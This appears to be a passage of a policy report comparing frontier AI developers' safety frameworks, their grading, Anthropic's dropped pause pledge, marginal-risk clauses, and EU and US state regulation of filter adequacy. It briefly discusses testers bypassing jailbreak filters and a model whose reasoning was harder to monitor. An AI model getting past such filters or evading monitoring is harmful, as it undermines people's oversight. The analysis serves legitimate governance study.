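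Meta's framework covers only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, not currently possible without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irreparable. If a model helped criminals steal $3 billion over six months and the banks eventually recovered the money, Meta could argue that the theft fell outside its framework because the damage was neither immediate nor irreparable. One reviewer complained that the framework "narrows what counts as in-scope risk".

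Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes a more specific promise about weapons. Its first threshold is a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such models, Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", which screen for dangerous requests and answers. Someone with test results for both could check whether the filters had become worse. Anthropic also expects to be able to argue strongly that small groups won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't guarantee this because attackers keep adapting.

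That policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, which Anthropic covers in its compliance framework.

### How the frameworks score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so the methods for closing much of the gap are already known.

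| Area | Best of peers on every criterion | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Mitigation and monitoring | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 39% | 17% |

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They tended to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most also hedged on important steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider". Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may be more useful to companies improving their own risk management than to outsiders holding those companies to account.

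A low score doesn't prove that a company's safeguards are weak. The study graded what companies had written down, and checked whether a commitment was present rather than whether it was good. A company that never described its excellent filter would score badly. The criteria were also more demanding than the law, so a company that scored 18% hasn't necessarily neglected 82% of its legal duties. Signatories of the EU Code give the AI Office unredacted frameworks and detailed Model Reports, which may contain the figures missing from public documents.

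The Future of Life Institute's panel gave letter grades for the frameworks of nine companies, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026:

| Company | Grade for its framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | C- |
| xAI | D |
| Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | D-, with no published framework |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | F, with no published framework |

xAI's framework was therefore worth only one step more than having none. Mistral signed the EU Code, but its lack of a public framework doesn't show a breach. It owes the AI Office a framework only if it has a model with systemic risk, and the Office could hold a document that the public hasn't seen.

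The evidence sheets show each company's wording beside the relevant measures of the Code, but the panel's grades are opinions about quality and don't determine whether any company complied. Both studies put Anthropic first, but they aren't fully independent. The Institute organised its evidence on frameworks using categories developed by SaferAI, the non-profit behind the study by Stelling and colleagues. The Institute also campaigns for stronger rules, and one reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex.

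### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic dropped its best-known promise on 24 February 2026, after Stelling and colleagues had graded it. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had publicly committed "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Its policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

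Anthropic's main stated reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It argues that if it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. PC Gamer reported that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also found that listing the exact controls for future models was too rigid, and it now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make for a model's safety.

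The company still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which involve what it calls a "highly capable" model:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good.

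The threshold for "highly capable" is very high. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. A model that could guide a novice through making a virus might fall well short of this, in which case neither promise to delay would apply. They also don't apply when a rival is close behind and careless, which is when commercial pressure to cut corners is likely to be greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

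GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, stresses that Anthropic didn't lower any of its existing mitigations. The company also took on new duties. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that assesses the remaining risk and explains why the benefits justify it. Outsiders must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, can also request a review. The reviewers can publicly disagree with Anthropic's reasoning, which goes further than the compliance audit in Illinois.

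Critics still saw a large loss. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now rely on arguments that seemed reasonable to itself, though he credited the company with admitting this openly. The earlier pledge was never a firm guarantee, because Anthropic could rewrite it at any time, but a breach would have been easy to see. Outsiders will find it much harder to show that Anthropic has broken a promise to explain why a model's benefits exceed its risks.

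### The case for and against marginal-risk clauses

A marginal-risk clause lets a developer relax its safeguards because other companies' models already pose a comparable risk. Anthropic's version applies when the company argues that its own risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic relies partly on that argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic sets no level of absolute risk above which it can no longer use the argument.

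OpenAI's framework also allows it to adjust requirements in response to competitors, according to a reviewer on the Institute's panel. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors. Meta tests whether a harm would be impossible without general-purpose AI by considering what people can do with textbooks and ordinary software, so a rival's dangerous chatbot doesn't by itself make the harm less new.

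An invented example shows why marginal-risk clauses are attractive to a single company and dangerous for everyone. Five companies sell models that could help someone make a virus, and an attacker needs only one with a weak filter. The yearly chance of an attack is 1.2% if all five filters are weak and 1.15% if four are. A company that improves its filter while the others do nothing therefore reduces the risk by:

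1.2% − 1.15% = 0.05 percentage points.

Each company can truthfully say that its own filter hardly matters. But if all five improve their filters, most of the 1.2% disappears.

The best argument for a clause is that a strict filter can drive customers to a less careful rival. If that rival then earns enough to overtake the careful company, the public may end up less safe. This argument is fairly convincing if the safeguard is expensive and the rival's model is as dangerous. It is weak if the filter costs little and blocks few legitimate questions, because few customers would leave.

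The argument also depends on facts that are hard to establish. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which of its competitor scenarios applies. A company under pressure to release a model has a reason to assume that its rivals' safeguards are weak. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken collectively if companies measure themselves against each other, since each company that relaxes its standards gives the next a lower one to cite.

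### The AI Office's answer

The AI Office discussed these clauses with Code signatories on 17 July 2026, at the fourth meeting of a taskforce on how signatories carry out the Code. It told them to use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to a summary by the civil-society project CADE, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

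The German site Digital Magazin (2026) dates the Office's report of the meeting to 3 August. It says a developer must identify the competing model and document the checks it still carries out, and that the Office can reject the evidence. CADE's account contains none of those details, so they may be the site's interpretation. The site also notes that the Office hadn't settled on a method for deciding whether a competitor's model is less safe.

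A developer could defend a marginal-risk clause by citing the Code's requirement to justify why the systemic risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. It could argue that little risk stems from a model that only duplicates what attackers already have. Similar reasoning underlies the Code's security exemption for a model that is inferior to one anyone can download. An official could reply that the drafters wrote that exemption for theft and included nothing like it for misuse. The official's argument seems stronger when the rival's model is available only through a filtered service, because the rival could still strengthen the filter or withdraw the model.

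California's attorney general would have weaker grounds to act. SB 53 doesn't prohibit a marginal-risk clause, so a developer that publishes one and applies it honestly is following its framework. Because the clause is already in the framework, using it might not count as a change that the developer has to justify publicly.

### Did legal force weaken the promises?

Anthropic dropped its pledge less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but the law was probably not the reason. The pledge was in the company's voluntary policy, so removing it did little to reduce the company's exposure to penalties for breaking a framework. The reasons Anthropic gave concerned competition and rigid rules.

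Anthropic had also loosened several promises before SB 53 became law, as the changelog in its current policy shows:

- In October 2024 it replaced a sixfold buffer in its testing rules with a more general requirement, because the science was too immature to predict the right size for a buffer.
- In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one.
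- In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards, because it thought that misuse through jailbreaks was a more likely route to harm than theft of the weights.

OpenAI's current framework also predates SB 53. The Institute's reviewers also criticised Google DeepMind and Meta for retreating from promises to pause, and described a general pattern in which companies needn't apply strict safeguards if their competitors don't. Competition explains that pattern at least as well as fear of penalties does. Companies may have expected regulation and weakened their promises before it arrived, but nothing in Anthropic's stated reasons supports this.

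Anthropic's decision to keep two documents is the stronger evidence that law affects what developers promise. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework in December 2025, it said SB 53 would ensure that companies couldn't quietly abandon their commitments. That protection covers only the compliance framework, which is enforceable, and according to Gallagher, Anthropic's more specific promises about safeguards are in the other document. The ban on misleading statements applies to both.

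Legal requirements have also made frameworks broader. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four compulsory risks. Its voluntary policy has no threshold for either. Google DeepMind's updated framework covers manipulation and the internal use of models. The Code also requires developers to always have a tier above any their models have reached, which is close to the commitment on future tests that Anthropic dropped in March 2025. Signatories can no longer drop that kind of planning at will.

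Tiers can also lead to real restrictions. Anthropic built its filters and access controls against biological weapons under older policies that required stronger safeguards once a model reached a capability threshold. It has kept them since rewriting those policies, and only trusted users can get exemptions from the filters. OpenAI ran a cyber monitor on GPT-5.3-Codex after deciding to treat the model as High capability.

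Companies also sometimes go beyond their written promises. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. The Institute cites Mythos as a model that its own developer judged too consequential to release without robust restrictions. Anthropic's voluntary policy had no cyber threshold requiring such restrictions, and according to Gallagher, neither did its compliance framework. The company could therefore have loosened the restrictions when a rival released a similar model, without breaking a specific promise in either document.

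## Judging adequacy or checking the explanation

In 2028, with all the laws in force, a hypothetical developer sells one model in the EU and across the United States. It has signed the EU Code and is large enough to fall under all three state laws. Its framework has a tier for models that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and the developer promises "proportionate safeguards" for any model that reaches that tier. The model reaches it, and the developer releases the model with a filter. Outside testers then get past the filter in 30% of their attempts. The developer publishes the figure, and no one has been harmed.

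### One filter under five sets of rules

The EU's AI Office has the most grounds to object. Measure 1.1 of the Code requires at least a high-level description of the mitigations for each tier, and the framework's phrase "proportionate safeguards" doesn't describe any. The filter is a bigger problem, because it must be sufficiently robust under attack, and the company may keep selling the model only if the remaining risk is acceptable.

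The company would also have struggled to hide the result. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires the Model Report to include any available reports from outside evaluators who took part in the required tests. When outsiders test a model already on sale, the developer must not retaliate against those who follow the Code's rules for testers, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

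A 30% bypass rate doesn't prove a breach. The company might show that the successful attempts produced only textbook biology, or that identity checks keep most attackers away from the model. The Office would have to test those claims. If its evaluation raised serious and substantiated concern, it could ask for a better filter under Article 93. Because the Code is voluntary, the Office could fine the company only by showing an intentional or negligent breach of the Act itself, most likely of Article 55.

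California's attorney general has much less basis for a challenge. The company can say that it considered the filter proportionate, and SB 53 sets no other standard for proportionality. The attorney general could argue that such a thin promise isn't a framework at all, or that the word "proportionate" misleads the public. The company has a good answer to the second argument, because it published the 30% figure.

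New York's attorney general would have a stronger case against the framework itself, because the amended RAISE Act requires it to describe mitigations "in detail". Winning would bring a penalty of up to $1 million and a better framework, but the company could leave the filter unchanged. In Illinois, the auditor would have to either decide what "proportionate" required and report whether the company had complied, or report that the promise was too vague to audit.

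Nobody can claim damages for negligence yet, because nobody has been hurt. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts. California's act does not expressly rule them out, though only the state's attorney general can seek the penalties. If an attack happened, the victims could sue under ordinary negligence law and use the 30% result to help show that the company knew about the weakness. They might also cite the EU Code as evidence of what a prudent developer does. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's safety chapter a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations worldwide. The company would probably blame the attacker, and the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act expressly leaves it free to argue that someone else was responsible.

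### The same filter with a number attached

Now change one fact. The framework promised a bypass rate below 5%.

California's attorney general can now sue the company for failing to comply with its own framework, and doesn't have to prove that 5% was the right standard. The company might dispute how the testers counted attempts, or say its promise covered only its own test. Those defences would fail if the framework specified the test and the testers used it. The same gap would be a breach in New York and Illinois, and the Illinois auditor would have to report it if it was material.

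The EU analysis changes less. The broken promise helps the Office, because a signatory must implement its framework, and the 5% figure shows what the company itself once thought appropriate. But the Office still has to ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and a company can meet a 5% target without making the risk acceptable. Suppose a user makes ten attempts, each with the same independent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

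1 − 0.70^10 = 97% with a 30% bypass rate;

1 − 0.95^10 = 40% with a 5% bypass rate.

Real attackers learn from their failures, so they might succeed more often. The Office could therefore object to a filter with a 4% bypass rate if a single success gave the user a working recipe, although the same filter would satisfy the promise in California.

| Rules | Who could act | Framework promises "proportionate safeguards" | Framework promises a rate below 5% |
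|---|---|---|---|
| Code and Article 55 | AI Office | Possible case that the filter is too weak | Same case, with the broken promise as extra evidence |
| SB 53 | Attorney general | Probably no breach | Breach |
| Amended RAISE Act | Attorney general | Framework probably lacks detail | Breach |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor reports; attorney general sues | Hard to audit; probably no breach | Breach |
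| Negligence | Victims | No claim before harm | No claim before harm |

The model, the filter and the danger are the same in the last two columns, but the outcome under SB 53 differs because the company worded one sentence differently.

### The case for checking explanations

One argument for having officials check only the explanation is that developers know their models best. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) studies laws that make firms plan how to control their own risks, and lists several potential advantages: the people with the most information make the decisions, the measures may cost less and work better, and managers are more willing to follow rules they wrote themselves.

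Coglianese and Lazer also say the approach can work well when firms differ from one another and the regulator can't easily monitor the results. AI clearly fits the second condition but fits the first less well. A handful of companies sell broadly similar models, often behind similar filters, so one rule might suit most of them.

The best reply is that knowing a model well doesn't tell a company how much danger the public should accept. Martino Lena points out that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than before, but released the model and treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. OpenAI's engineers were the best judges of how much harder monitoring had become, but they had no special authority on whether everyone else should accept the result.

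Officials can also close some of the knowledge gap. Outsiders found the 30% bypass rate in the example. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's web edition, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, more than twice its size in July 2026, and to pay technical staff much more.

The next premise is that methods change quickly. An official who approved a filter in 2025 might be defending an obsolete one by 2027. Martino Lena, who wants more scrutiny of developers, accepts that fixed safety standards may be the wrong target for this reason. But this is an argument against prescribing a method, and officials can review adequacy without doing that. The phrase "sufficiently robust" can apply to a filter that nobody has invented yet. It also leaves developers uncertain about what is required. That uncertainty is a serious objection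 to a surprise fine, but a much weaker one to an Article 93 request, which specifies what the developer should change.

Finally, disclosure lets people outside the company judge its safeguards. California's legislature wanted "standardized, and objective" reporting so that the government and the public would have accurate information. Customers, insurers and legislators could then put pressure on a careless company. But most of the people an engineered virus would kill are not the company's customers, and a customer who wants help with difficult chemistry might even prefer a weaker filter.

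Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* is harsher. It rates SB 53 against ten principles and finds three partly met, five met only vaguely and two not met at all. Some of the principles, such as intellectual property in training data, have little to do with catastrophic risk, so the overall score matters less than the criticism of the safety rules. The analysis concludes that the act provides only "disclosure of intentions". That understates the duty to follow a framework, which gave the attorney general a case over the 5% promise, but it fairly describes what the public gets from a company that promises "proportionate safeguards".

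### The case for judging adequacy

The opposing argument starts from the fact that a developer pays for its safeguards but bears only a small part of the harm they prevent, as in the earlier negligence example. Defenders of lighter rules can correctly reply that a company whose model helped start an epidemic would lose its reputation and perhaps its business, and that some developers already do more than they promised. But a company already close to bankruptcy has little to lose by taking a risk.

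Developers can also set themselves easy targets. A company that expects testers to beat its filter 30% of the time can promise to keep the rate below 35%. But officials can choose bad targets too, and an overly strict one would stop biologists from doing useful work.

Companies may stop looking for weaknesses if officials can use the results against them. This is a particular danger under SB 53, which doesn't specify how rigorously a developer must test its own filter. The Code requires demanding tests and normally outside evaluators, so a signatory can't avoid unfavorable results by not testing. A state that introduced adequacy review would also need to require testing.

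Developers also gain by being vague, as the company with the empty promise probably would in California. New York's requirement for detail works well against a vague promise of "proportionate safeguards", but not against the company that promises 35%, because that promise is already detailed.

The case for adequacy review seems stronger the more officials can test safeguards themselves. They don't need a complete theory of acceptable risk to object to a filter that fails 97% of the time against someone willing to try ten times. They would need a more complete theory to settle whether a bypass rate should be 1% or 2%, and they should probably give the developer more discretion in such disputes.

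### Lessons from food and chemical plants

Neither side can settle this from experience with AI, because the laws are too new. Food safety offers an older comparison. US inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled meat, a method known as "poke and sniff" that is poor at detecting bacteria. Coglianese and Lazer cite an official estimate linking unsafe food to 76 million illnesses and about 5,000 deaths a year. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to adopt a planning system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP).

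Each plant identifies the hazards at every stage of its production process. It finds the points where it can remove or reduce them, and sets a limit at each point. A plant that makes chicken pies might decide that the centre of every pie must reach 75°C. It then monitors the temperature, corrects any failure and keeps records. Under the rules, the plant chooses its own limits and methods, and it doesn't need approval for its plan before it starts work.

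So far this is very like SB 53. But government inspectors can read the plan and the records, and can also take their own samples. The plant breaks the rules if its plan fails to meet the government's requirements. It also breaks them if it ships contaminated food, such as pies containing salmonella, even if its temperature records are perfect. California's attorney general is more like an inspector who may check the thermometer readings but cannot act on what is in the pie.

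Chemical plants are a closer match for AI in one respect, because inspectors can't measure the risk of an explosion by taking a sample. After the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India killed more than 2,000 people, American regulators looked for new ways to prevent such accidents. Rules adopted in 1992 require companies to analyse what could go wrong in their processes, write procedures to reduce the danger and ensure that staff follow them.

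Coglianese and Lazer conclude from these cases and one on pollution that regulation through firms' own plans can work under the right conditions. They also warn that it is often unclear what "good management" means. Their work is more informative about when the approach suits a problem than about how many illnesses or accidents it prevents. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, called the empirical studies "relatively few" and said researchers had made little effort to bring the results together. This evidence is a weak basis for confidence that frontier developers' plans will prevent disasters that are much rarer than food poisoning.

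The research also suggests that regulators can rely on firms' plans without accepting whatever they contain. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, describe a system in which firms regulate themselves internally and the government keeps the power to oversee whether their management is adequate. SB 53 adopts internal self-regulation but largely omits government oversight of its adequacy.

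### Designs in between

A legislature could set minimum mitigations and leave everything above them to the developer. For any model at the virus tier, it might require identity checks and a filter that outside testers have attacked for a fixed number of hours. The Code already takes a similar approach to security by listing measures. A minimum would catch a company that relies on a list of banned words. However, companies may design their filters to pass the official test, and a minimum that nobody updates will soon be too low.

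A safety case asks more of the developer. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for every step. The company in the example might argue that its filter stops 70% of attempts, that it closes an account after three suspicious questions, and that few attackers will therefore succeed. An official can check the reasoning:

1 − 0.70^3 = 66%.

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about two-thirds of attackers would get an answer before losing their account. Anyone who lost an account could then open another. The Code's Model Report resembles a safety case because it justifies why the risk is acceptable. A safety case is a form of adequacy review only if someone outside the company can reject it, and is just a longer explanation if the state may only confirm that the company wrote one.

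Officials could also compare developers. Suppose they run the same attack on five developers' models at the same tier and get bypass rates of 4%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 30%. They could ask the fifth developer to explain its rate without first deciding what rate is acceptable. Martino Lena's proposed public list of developers' choices would also help by showing which developers are consistent outliers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) already compares eight developers' governance arrangements with the relevant measures of the Code, so some comparison is possible from public documents alone.

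Better comparisons would need better records. The Illinois Senate version of SB 315 requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, to make claims about models easier to verify. New York's original bill went further and, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, would have required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for outsiders to repeat them. New York could recover part of this by using its new office's power over reporting to make every large developer publish results from the same attack test.

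Comparing companies with one another doesn't show that their safeguards are inadequate when the whole industry is careless. If all five filters let through 30% of attempts, no company looks worse than the others, and an official who thinks 30% is too high has to explain why. Judge Hand did this in the tugboat case, where he faulted tugs for lacking radios even though the industry had not generally adopted them.
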